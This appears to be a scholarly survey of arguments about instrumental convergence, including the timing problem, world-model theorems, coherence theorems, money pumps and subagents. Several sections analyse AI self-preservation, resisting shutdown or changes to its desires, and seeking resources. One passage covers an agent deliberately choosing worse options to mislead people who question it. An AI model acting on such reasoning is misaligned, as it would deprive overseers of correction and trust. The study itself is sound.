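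*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that the means–ends principle does not support goal preservation. It distinguishes means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom's thesis is supposed to hold for agents with almost any goal, however strange, so its defenders can rely only on means-rationality.

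Southan, Ward and Semler give the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. Nobody offers her cake on Monday, and that night she decides to abandon the goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. The three authors argue that Ronya never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time, because she no longer has the goal when she is offered cake.

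Southan argues only that an agent would not be instrumentally irrational if it changed its goals. Southan does not predict that AI systems will do this, and accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong uses another of the paper's examples, slightly simplified, to dispute its argument. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. The commenter holds that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is not doing something she knows is necessary.

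Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this reply and call it the delay objection. They agree that ensuring one will lack a necessary means is normally irrational, as it would be if Marian threw away the paint. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the wall goes unpainted, Marian no longer has the goal of painting it.

The commenter answers that means-irrationality is failing to take the means to one's goal, not failing to achieve it. This seems right, since someone can take every sensible step and still fail through bad luck. In another debate, Brunero argues in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* that a person can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before starting to act on it. If so, Marian's failure can occur on the first day.

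The objection is less convincing in Ronya's case. Her goal might be to eat cake only for as long as she wants cake, so she would lose nothing by dropping the goal. Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue even if she later stops wanting it to be. Whether an agent has reason to preserve a goal therefore depends on whether the goal still applies after the agent stops having it.

Other participants frame this as a question about how the agent judges the future. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips a day for two days. On the first day, it can either keep its goal of making paperclips or change its goal for the second day to counting grains of sand. If it changes its goal, it will count 1,000 grains that day. Each paperclip made or grain counted is worth one point to an agent with that goal.

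| How the agent judges the future | Keep the goal | Switch goals | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal on both days | 20 | 10 | Keeps the goal |
| By whatever goal it has on each day | 20 | 1,010 | Switches |
| By counting failures of goals it has at the time | 0 failures | 0 failures | Either |

An agent in the first row maximises Σ V₀(s_t), where s_t is the state of the world at time t and V₀ is how the agent currently values states. An agent in the second row maximises Σ V_t(s_t), where V_t is how it will value states at time t. One commenter notes that such an agent would like to give itself an easy goal immediately. The third row is close to the view Southan defends in the discussion, that on Tuesday Ronya fails by "the goal" but not by "her goal".

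Expected-utility models normally use the rule in the first row. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the resulting argument that an agent that cares only about maximising a utility function, and foresees that some action would alter the function, will never choose that action. Even this rule allows harmless changes. One commenter imagines an agent whose goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone. If killing could not increase its paperclip output in the time remaining, the agent loses nothing by dropping the condition against killing.

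The same commenter objects that the timing problem affects only extremely short-sighted agents, which ignore what happens after their next step. Southan replies that short-sightedness is irrelevant, because an agent may foresee the whole future and still not care that a goal will fail if it will no longer have that goal by then.

The disagreement shows that goal preservation would be restored by adding a premise that the means–ends principle doesn't contain. The premise is that the agent must judge events at every later time by its present goals, including times when it will have different ones. An agent that expects to lose its goal then has a reason to prevent the loss. In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, Ferrero (2012) observes that the standard examples of rational requirements concern attitudes held at the same time, and that it is not obvious whether any genuine requirements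 hold across time.

One could also read the extra premise as a description of the agent's goals, since it specifies what the agent now wants for the future. A commenter who reads it this way argues that AI systems will probably have such goals, because humans roughly do, current systems seem to, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it applies to fewer agents than Omohundro and Bostrom's claims, which they meant to cover even a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

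The timing problem also seems to affect self-preservation. A switched-off agent has no goals, so it does not fail to pursue any goal it has at the time. If Ronya may drop her goal, then by the same reasoning the coffee robot may let someone turn it off. The argument for self-preservation therefore appears to need the same extra premise, that the robot now wants the coffee delivered even if it is later switched off and no longer wants this.

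### Competence instead of coherence

The means–ends principle concerns what an agent does given its own beliefs, which may be hard for an observer to discover. An observer can measure bounded regret without knowing those beliefs, because it concerns how often the agent succeeds. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses bounded regret to prove that a sufficiently competent agent must have learned how its environment works.

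The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has a finite number of states, and its transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Someone gives it a goal, and its policy determines each action from that goal and everything that has happened so far.

Each goal consists of steps that the agent must complete in order, such as reaching a given state eventually or in the next moment. The number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed sequence of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot does better to look for the engineer.

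The agent satisfies the condition if, for every goal of depth n or less,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible probability of success.

The number δ is the fraction by which the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If that policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. Because the condition is relative to the best possible policy, an agent may fail often at a hard task and still meet it.

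### How the choices reveal the probabilities

The theorem's proof uses the agent's choices to estimate the environment's probabilities. For example, a robot might face a stiff door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes, and the experimenter wants to find this figure.

The robot has a goal with two alternatives. It can turn left first and succeed if the door opens at most r times in 100 pushes, or turn right first and succeed if the door opens more than r times. Its first turn shows which alternative it has chosen. Between pushes, it may take as long as it needs to return to the door.

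Turning right is better for small r, because the door will almost certainly open more than r times, and turning left is better for large r. A perfect agent switches when r reaches 30, because the chance of at most 29 openings is 46 per cent and the chance of at most 30 is 55 per cent. The experimenter can raise r one step at a time until the agent switches, and so learn that the probability is about 0.3. They can repeat this for every action and outcome without examining the robot's internal workings.

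The answer is less precise for an imperfect agent. If δ is 0.2, the robot may choose wrongly at r = 29 or r = 30, where the worse alternative is more than 80 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. At r = 28 and r = 31, the worse alternative is only about 60 per cent as likely to succeed, so the robot must choose correctly. The switch therefore lies between 29 and 31, inclusive.

Richens and colleagues prove that for any n above 1, the error in each estimate is at most

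√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability. The table gives this limit for an event with a probability of one half.

| Depth of goals (n) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.101 | 0.225 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Longer goals can compensate for a high failure rate. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have learned an accurate model if it does so on long enough goals.

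However, Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve in the next step, its policy gives no information about the size of any probability. To choose between two corridors, such an agent needs to know which is more likely to lead to the kitchen, but not whether the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1.

The condition is demanding, because an agent violates it by always failing at even one goal. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that violate it, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Longer training let the agents handle deeper goals, but every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth. The recovery method still worked well on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This suggests that the result does not depend on perfect reliability, at least in a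 small, fully observable environment.

### How this compares with Savage's axioms

The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it assigned probabilities to events and maximised expected utility. His theorem also derives a model of the world from an agent's choices, but it starts from different premises and yields a different model.

Savage requires the agent to rank all its possible actions, whereas Richens and colleagues need to know only which action it takes. Savage's probabilities describe what the agent appears to believe, which may be wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that one might fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts completely at random. Their own theorem recovers the real probabilities because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds.

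The bounded-regret result is described as free of rationality assumptions, which is true if the phrase refers to axioms like Savage's. A bounded-regret agent can even have circular preferences. Suppose it can achieve goals A, B and C with probabilities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. It pursues A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. Its worst choice is C over A, which gives it a 0.70 chance of success when 0.80 was possible. That is a shortfall of one eighth, and a δ of 0.2 allows up to one fifth.

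But bounded regret is in some ways stronger than coherence. The walker who wrongly thinks rain is unlikely can satisfy every coherence axiom and still get soaked repeatedly. Bounded regret excludes that walker if staying dry is one of the goals and δ is small. It also requires the agent to try to achieve any goal it is given, which is a strong assumption about a system that might have its own goals.

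Richens and colleagues also give a version based on the agent's beliefs. It assumes that the agent has a model of the world and comes within δ of the best success rate according to that model. The same method then recovers the model, whether or not it is accurate. The assumption amounts to a numerical means–ends principle, which requires the agent's choices to be good, but not perfect, according to its own model.

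### Agents that randomise

The original theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can fully observe its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For the door goals, an agent that randomises could toss a coin to decide which way to turn, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of success whatever r is. If δ is one half or more, this is always good enough, so the agent need not learn anything, and its choices contain no information about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below one half when the agent may randomise.

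With that restriction, the agent must favour the better alternative whenever it is better by a large enough margin. For example, if δ is 0.2, the agent must turn left more than half the time when turning left has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of success. The experimenter can look for the value of r at which the agent's more frequent choice changes. For a fixed δ, the error still falls at least as fast as 1/√n, but the guarantee becomes very weak as δ approaches one half.

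Cifuentes also narrows the range of goals the agent must handle. The door goals are complicated because "at most 30 openings" covers an enormous number of possible sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes shows that goals with a "width" of 2, which combine far fewer component goals, are enough. The number of goals the agent must handle still grows exponentially with depth, but much more slowly than the number of all goals of that depth.

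### What the theorems imply for safety

Many proposals for making AI safe need an accurate model of the agent's environment, for instance to check a plan's consequences before the agent acts. Richens and colleagues worry that agents may become capable in environments that people cannot model. Under their theorem, people could instead extract a model from the agent, and the guarantee on the model's accuracy improves as the agent gets better at long tasks.

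This would require asking the agent a very large number of questions and trusting it to pursue the goals it is given. An agent that deliberately chose the worse alternative could mislead the people questioning it. It would also violate the bounded-regret condition, so the theorem would not apply.

The guarantee is weak for rare events, which may include the worst accidents. If an event has a probability of 0.001, n is 1,000 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0015, so the recovered model might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that agents may succeed at most tasks without learning about unlikely transitions.

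The result lends some support to Bostrom's expectation that capable agents will recognise useful means, since an agent that can achieve many multi-step goals must have learned a great deal about the consequences of its actions. But Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy contains this information. They do not show that the agent uses it to plan, or settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

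The theorem also excludes permanent shutdown, the event that matters most to the argument about self-preservation, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent cannot return from permanent shutdown. A competent agent may well learn that shutdown would end its work, but the theorem does not prove that it must. The theorem also does not imply that the agent would resist, because it does not restrict what the agent wants when nobody has given it a goal.

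## The view that goals, and not rationality, carry the conclusions

Several critics argue that little about an agent's behavior follows from rationality assumptions, whether weak or strong. They hold that the alarming predictions depend on further premises about goals, which are often unstated in the usual arguments.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, grants the coherence argument and denies that anything dangerous follows from it. He takes an arbitrary policy, which specifies an action after every possible history, and defines a utility function to suit it:

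U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step. An agent that departs from it at any step earns less, so the policy maximises U.

Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch once a second, and a utility function U gives it one point for each second it follows this policy. Over a minute, it scores 60. If someone reaches for its off switch and it spends one second pushing the hand away, it scores 59. If it ignores the hand and loses power after 20 seconds, it still scores 60, because its policy without power is to lie still. The robot is a perfect expected-utility maximiser, yet it has no reason to protect itself or gather resources.

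Nobody can exploit the robot either, since it wants nothing that a trader could take. By the same construction, the traveller who spent $150 on taxis and ended up back in Berkeley can count as rational. If their utility function assigns a point to each of those rides, the trip gave them what they wanted.

Shah's other examples are an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" and one that follows a table of random actions. He thinks such agents could even be intelligent. A robot might contain an accurate model of the world that has no effect on what it does.

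The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't exclude these agents, because it doesn't specify what an outcome is. If outcomes are complete histories and the world is deterministic, an observer only sees the agent choose one history over the others. The observer can rank that history first without violating any axiom.

Shah agrees that nobody would build a twitching robot, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build robots. He also notes that Omohundro argues that systems that already have goals will become expected-utility maximisers. That argument does not let us infer goals from expected-utility maximisation.

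Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a slight error might assign 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe. The fear makes sense only for functions that are wrong about something important.

### Limits on which utility functions count

A natural response is that U is too contrived to count. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore that connection is to limit the utility functions an agent may have.

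Suppose utility may depend only on snapshots of the world. A robot swings its arm from left to right and back, although it could keep the arm on either side, and a snapshot records only the arm's position. If one position had higher utility, the robot would do better to keep its arm there, so swinging is optimal only if both positions have the same utility. If we also rule out indifference between the positions, the robot no longer counts as an expected-utility maximiser.

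This limit also excludes some reasonable goals. A writer may want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot can show whether that has happened, because the records might be lost or forged. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo concludes that Shah is broadly right, although Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions of preference he used.

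Another limit is the simplicity of the utility function. Shah himself expects an agent that explicitly stores and maximises a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a stored function has to be fairly simple. This excludes the random agent. If it chooses between two options every second for ten seconds, it can face 1,023 different histories, and U needs a separate entry for each.

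However, simplicity doesn't determine what the twitching robot will do. One simple function gives a point for every twitch, so the robot should push the hand away, because it gets 59 points if it does and 20 if it loses power. Another simple function gives a point for every second in which the robot either twitches or has no power, so the robot should ignore the hand.

One could instead consider only the utility functions that training is likely to produce. Developers have no reason to reward random twitching, but they can reward how a system acts as well as what it achieves. For example, a trading program might make the most profitable trade if that trade is legal and otherwise make none. It would maximise a function that assigns 1 to each choice that follows this rule, and it would be worth building. Whether training produces this program or one that maximises only profit is an empirical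 question.

All these limits are reasonable premises to consider, but they concern the form or origin of the agent's goals. Anyone who adds one concedes Shah's point that the rationality assumption was not enough.

Grace objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, while forecasts depend on what is probable. An agent with conflicting preferences faces pressure to become coherent, as in her gym example, even if some utility function already fits its behaviour.

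Grace expects this pressure to produce few twitching robots, because AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. This seems right for systems trained to be useful, but it is again a premise about goals. Grace accepts that an agent is already coherent if it values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days, and that it therefore has no obvious internal reason to change.

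### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts a strong rationality assumption and asks what follows from it when we know nothing about the agent's goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent that maximises expected utility and whose desires are drawn at random. If some act is a useful means to most ends, this agent should be especially likely to choose it.

Gallow calls a complete way that things might turn out a "world". The agent's desires give each world W a number D(W), and the expected utility of an act A is

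Σ P_A(W) D(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if the agent does A. A world includes the agent's own choice, so two different acts never lead to the same world. This allows an agent that calculates digits of pi to dislike interrupting its work to attack humanity, even if the attack would yield more digits.

The random draw has to meet three conditions:

- **Equal averages.** Before we learn the agent's desires, we expect every world to satisfy them equally well.
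- **Symmetry.** The value of each world is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it.
- **Independence.** Learning how much the agent values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the others. This is unrelated to the independence axiom for lotteries.

It follows that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If μ is the average value of a world, the difference in expected utility between A and B is

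Σ [P_A(W) − P_B(W)] × [D(W) − μ].

The terms are independent and each is symmetric around zero, so their sum is also symmetric around zero and is positive as often as it is negative. Any bias must come from choices among three or more acts, or from the way one choice affects later ones.

### The three biases

The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow derives it by also assuming that the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then σ√(Σ P_A(W)²), which is largest when the act is certain to lead to one particular world. The table compares three acts.

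| Act | Where it leads | Standard deviation of expected utility | Chance that it is the best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One world for certain | σ | 38% |
| B | Two equally likely worlds | 0.71σ | 33% |
| C | Four equally likely worlds | 0.50σ | 29% |

Act C averages over four worlds, and the good ones tend to cancel out the bad ones, so its expected utility is seldom extreme. Act A involves no averaging, so it is the most likely to be the best act and also the most likely to be the worst.

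The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose the agent will choose between prizes *a* and *b*, but can first change its desires so that it will choose *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it will get whichever prize it now prefers. It therefore compares one world, in which it has changed and gets *a*, with the better of two worlds in which it has not changed. If the values of the three worlds come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three.

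The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent can take prize *a* today or wait and take one of four other prizes on later days. An agent that uses backward induction compares *a* with the best of the other four, so it waits 80 per cent of the time. An agent that picks a complete plan and sticks to it also waits 80 per cent of the time, because four of its five plans begin by waiting. In more complicated decisions, the size of the bias may differ between the two kinds of agent.

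### Why the biases support catastrophe only weakly

Gallow counts an act as favoured if the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n options. When n is large, that can still be a small chance. Someone naming a number between one and a billion is more likely to name 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't name either. Gallow also proves that, under his conditions, an agent with three options has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing any one of them.

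The biases also match Bostrom's list poorly. The bias against chance could discourage self-improvement, because an agent that makes itself more intelligent may find its own later choices harder to predict. It could also discourage a plan to eliminate humanity, which would depend on how people responded, and that is hard to predict.

Keeping more choices open can also put an agent's survival at risk. Suppose an agent can play up to ten rounds of Russian roulette, each with a one-in-six chance of death, and can stop safely before any round. Ten of its eleven possible plans begin with playing a round. If each plan is equally likely to suit its desires best, it will probably play.

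The bias towards keeping desires is the most worrying, since it gives the agent a reason to resist people who want to shut it down and change its desires. But the same people might be useful to the agent in other ways. Gallow concludes that we can't tell how dangerous the agent is without knowing more about its desires and its situation.

One might reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at so little cost that it would be bound to do so. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so the claim that its costs are low is already a claim about what it wants.

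*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's argument by adding that some predictions may also need assumptions about a system's architecture. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) looks for a version of the thesis that is both more precise and true.

### Similar worlds and similar values

Readers of *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of Gallow's paper, objected to his independence condition. They expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, should value a world with 1,000 of them nearly as much as one with 1,001.

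This is a serious objection, but it does not always favour Bostrom. Suppose the agent that could change its desires cares only about which prize it gets. Half the time it prefers *b* and keeps its desires, and half the time it prefers *a* and is indifferent. It never has a reason to change, so the bias towards keeping its desires is stronger. But if the four later prizes in the waiting example are so alike that the agent values them equally, having four of them is no better than having one, and the chance that it waits falls from 80 to 50 per cent.

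Gallow's result about pairs implies that a particular plan that begins by improving technology is no more likely to be preferred than one that doesn't. In another objection, a commenter pointed out that the best plan could still begin with better technology for almost all desires.

An agent that controls a dial illustrates the disagreement. The dial starts at zero, and at each of ten steps the agent can turn it up one notch, turn it down one notch or leave it alone. The agent can instead use the first step to install a better motor, which makes each later turn ten notches. If the agent wants the dial as close as possible to a target, and the target is equally likely to be anywhere from −90 to 90, it should install the motor for about 83 per cent of targets.

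Now suppose the agent places an independent random value on each complete sequence of actions, as in Gallow's model. Each of the four possible first steps begins the same number of plans, so the chance that the best plan starts with the motor is only 25 per cent. The agent is equally rational in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumptions about what it wants.

Gallow replied to the critics that his rationality assumptions were "just standard expected utility theory" and invited them to propose a better distribution of desires. Another commenter argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one real training produces, and that this distribution is far from obviously dangerous.

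### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument with two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of its goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. The conclusion is that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise but argues that we can't assess the second without an account of what "promotes" means. This problem arises before any question about how common various goals are.

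The obvious account is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline. Suppose the baseline is the chance of success just before the act. Artie, an academic, has a 95 per cent chance of tenure if they publish regularly, 75 per cent if sporadically and 0.1 per cent if never. Artie will almost certainly choose to publish regularly, so their chance of tenure is already about 91 per cent. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75 per cent and so, on this account, would work against tenure, although it is far better than never publishing.

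Sharadin's solution is to compare specific alternatives. Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes Artie's goal, and publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not. The claim about resources then divides in two:

- **Extreme resources rather than none.** Acquiring them promotes almost any goal, but this makes an agent dangerous only if it has no option in between.
- **Extreme resources rather than moderate ones.** An agent with a reason to prefer the extreme amount would be dangerous in many situations, but many goals provide no such reason. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

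On a rival account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If the goal is to count all the grains of sand on a beach, counting another grain improves the match, but acquiring a power station does not, unless the goal involves having one.

Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He adds that trying to get vast resources may not help an agent even when having them would, because the attempt is difficult and may fail disastrously.

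The exact form of the goal determines whether that risk is worth taking. Suppose a moderate plan has a 95 per cent chance of producing a trillion digits, an extreme plan has a 60 per cent chance of producing a thousand trillion, and either plan produces nothing if it fails. An expected-utility maximiser whose goal is only to produce at least a trillion digits will choose the moderate plan, but one whose utility rises by the same amount with every extra digit will choose the extreme plan, because it produces an average of 600 trillion digits instead of 0.95 trillion.

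## Whether avoiding sure losses forces an agent to maximise expected utility

The coherence argument starts from the premise that an agent will follow a dominated strategy in some situation unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. Writers on AI safety have often treated this premise as proven. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that nobody has proved it, and that it is false of some agents with preferential gaps.

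### The theorems people cite

Thornley goes through the results that usually appear in support of the premise.

| Result | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | The agent acts as if it maximises expected utility |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar axioms, including completeness | The same, with probabilities derived from the agent's preferences |
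| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets in line with its degrees of belief | If those degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or it updates them by a rule other than Bayes' rule, it will accept bets that together guarantee a loss |
| Cox's theorem | Conditions on degrees of belief | Degrees of belief behave like probabilities |
| Complete class theorem | A utility for every outcome, and so completeness and transitivity | An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities |

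The theorems in the first two rows do not mention losses. The Dutch book arguments do, but they restrict only the agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky relies on most, comes closest to the premise.

For example, suppose an agent can bet a dollar on heads, bet a dollar on tails, or pass. Its utility is its profit in dollars, which is 2 if it wins a bet, −1 if it loses, and 0 if it passes. Passing is a dominated strategy, because an agent that chose its bet by tossing a fair coin of its own would average 0.5 however the original coin landed. Betting on heads is undominated, and it maximises expected utility for any agent that gives heads a probability of at least one half.

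The theorem derives probabilities from utilities that are already given, here 2, −1 and 0. Its proof treats each policy as a list of utilities, one for each possible world, and draws a line between the lists the agent can achieve and the lists that would be better. The slope of this line gives the probabilities. An agent with preferential gaps has no single utility for each outcome, so the proof fails at its first step.

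Thornley also finds a flaw in Omohundro's 2007 derivation. Omohundro argues that an agent must avoid circular preferences and concludes that it must rank all its options. But an agent can prefer A to B and B to C while having a preferential gap between A and C. These preferences are not circular, but they are neither complete nor transitive.

If that agent does not plan ahead, a trader can exploit it. The agent might choose C over A, pay a penny to swap C for B, and pay another to swap B for A, which leaves it two pennies poorer than if it had chosen A at once. An agent that uses backward induction foresees this and takes A. However, a commenter noticed that it would also pay a penny to take A immediately, although it might choose C if no trades were going to follow. It would therefore pay to avoid having more options. Thornley calls this behaviour weird and is inclined to call it irrational,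 but it is not a dominated strategy, since the agent never ends up with something worse than another outcome it could have had. Thornley has also become less sure that one should assume an AI knows its future trades, and without that assumption there may be reason to expect transitivity after all.

Several readers objected to Thornley's title, because theorems about coherence plainly exist. Shah agrees that the complete class theorem needs complete and transitive preferences, but thinks it harmless to leave this unsaid. That seems too generous, because completeness and transitivity are two of the four axioms that the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

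### A money pump for preferential gaps

If no theorem shows that an agent's preferences must be complete, a money-pump argument might. Thornley gives the example of a person with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, who prefers neither and would still prefer neither if a dollar were added to the egg.

Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg minus a dollar. The person prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. They hold A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. They don't prefer A to B, so they may accept. The trader then offers A− for B, and they may accept that too. If they do, they have paid a dollar to get their own egg back, even though they knew about both offers in advance. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

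Yudkowsky relied on the same idea in his reply to Thornley's post. He wrote that he would swap two goods whenever an agent cannot compare them, in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and that an agent with no preference should not object.

But the agent's preferences do not require it to accept, whereas the traveller with circular preferences among cities wants each taxi ride. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the person who gave up the egg for the album will not then accept the egg minus a dollar. They keep the album and have lost nothing by their own preferences.

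The rule would be unattractive if it sometimes made the agent choose against a preference. Thornley shows that it does not, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it uses backward induction:

1. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C.
2. The rule forbids B, because B is worse than A. The agent must therefore take C.
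3. This goes against its preferences only if C is worse than B.
4. In that case C is also worse than A, so both remaining options are worse than A.
5. An agent that looked ahead would have seen this and kept A, so the situation never arises.

A commenter found a flaw in the rule's original wording. Suppose someone turns down a sure $50 for a ticket with a 90 per cent chance of $100, and the ticket loses. If a friend then offers them $49, the rule requires them to refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 they turned down. Thornley accepted the point and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant since turning the option down.

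Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump in which the agent's preferences do compel each step. It relies on decision-tree separability, his name for the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. If so, a person who holds the album cannot be irrational to accept A−, since they can no longer get back the egg they gave up. Yet the two swaps together are irrational, and Gustafsson also holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. That choice must have been giving up the egg. He concludes that an agent must always keep A rather than move to a choice between B and A−, and builds his pump on this requirement.

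Separability has some appeal, because people often do badly when they dwell on options they no longer have. But using it to predict how AI will behave assumes the point in dispute. An agent that follows Thornley's rule lets rejected options affect its later choices because this protects it from losses. Another commenter finds the requirement itself implausible, because it forbids giving up an apple for a choice between a banana and a slightly worse apple, even for someone who is certain to choose the banana.

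### Choosing between whole plans

An agent can also do badly by missing gains. Suppose the person holding the egg can swap it for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. If they trade only for things they strictly prefer, they will refuse the album and never get the extra dollar.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) calls an agent opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The paper proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality to make agents opportunistic. The agent compares whole plans, discards any plan that is strictly worse than another that is or was available, and chooses freely among the rest. The table shows what can happen to an agent that starts with the egg.

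| How the agent chooses | Possible results when the offers are B, then A− | Possible results when the offers are B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each swap separately, and may accept or refuse when it has no preference | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Accepts a swap only if it prefers what it would get | A | A |
| Uses Petersen's rule | A or B | B or A+ |

Only Petersen's rule avoids both the loss in the middle column and the missed gain in the last one. Petersen proves that the rule always makes an agent opportunistic if the agent knows what each choice will lead to. This holds whether the agent makes a new plan at every step, uses backward induction, or fixes a plan at the start and keeps to it.

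The proof extends to uncertain outcomes. For an agent that makes a new plan at every step, it also requires that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Backward induction works without this condition, so it covers cases in which someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

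The agent's memory of earlier options matters. Petersen also shows that an agent using backward induction can fail to be opportunistic if it follows a similar rule that compares only the options still open.

These results refute the claim that every agent that does not maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situation. They do not show that a capable AI will use Petersen's rule, or that any gaps in its preferences will persist.

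### Agents made of subagents

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued on both sides of this question. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, mushroom or pepperoni. One can model this agent as a committee of two subagents, one that prefers mushroom and one that prefers pepperoni, each able to veto a swap. Any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options can be modelled by some committee of this kind.

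Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Traders who each maximise a utility function can make up a market that nobody can exploit for a sure profit, but the market as a whole need not have a utility function. The trades it accepts depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and that depends on past trades.

The AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that this was a mistake. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the character J points out that systems lose out in competition if others can drain their resources, but sees no similar reason for a system to stop having preferences that depend on its past. N answers that such a system misses free gains.

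*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) turns this into an argument about two people sharing a pizza. David gives mushroom a utility of 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John gives anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose they start with mushroom 20 per cent of the time and anchovy 80 per cent. They then receive one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. Before they know which pizza they will have, they can sign a contract to give up their vetoes.

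| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both always give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| John always gives up his veto, and David does so one time in four | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

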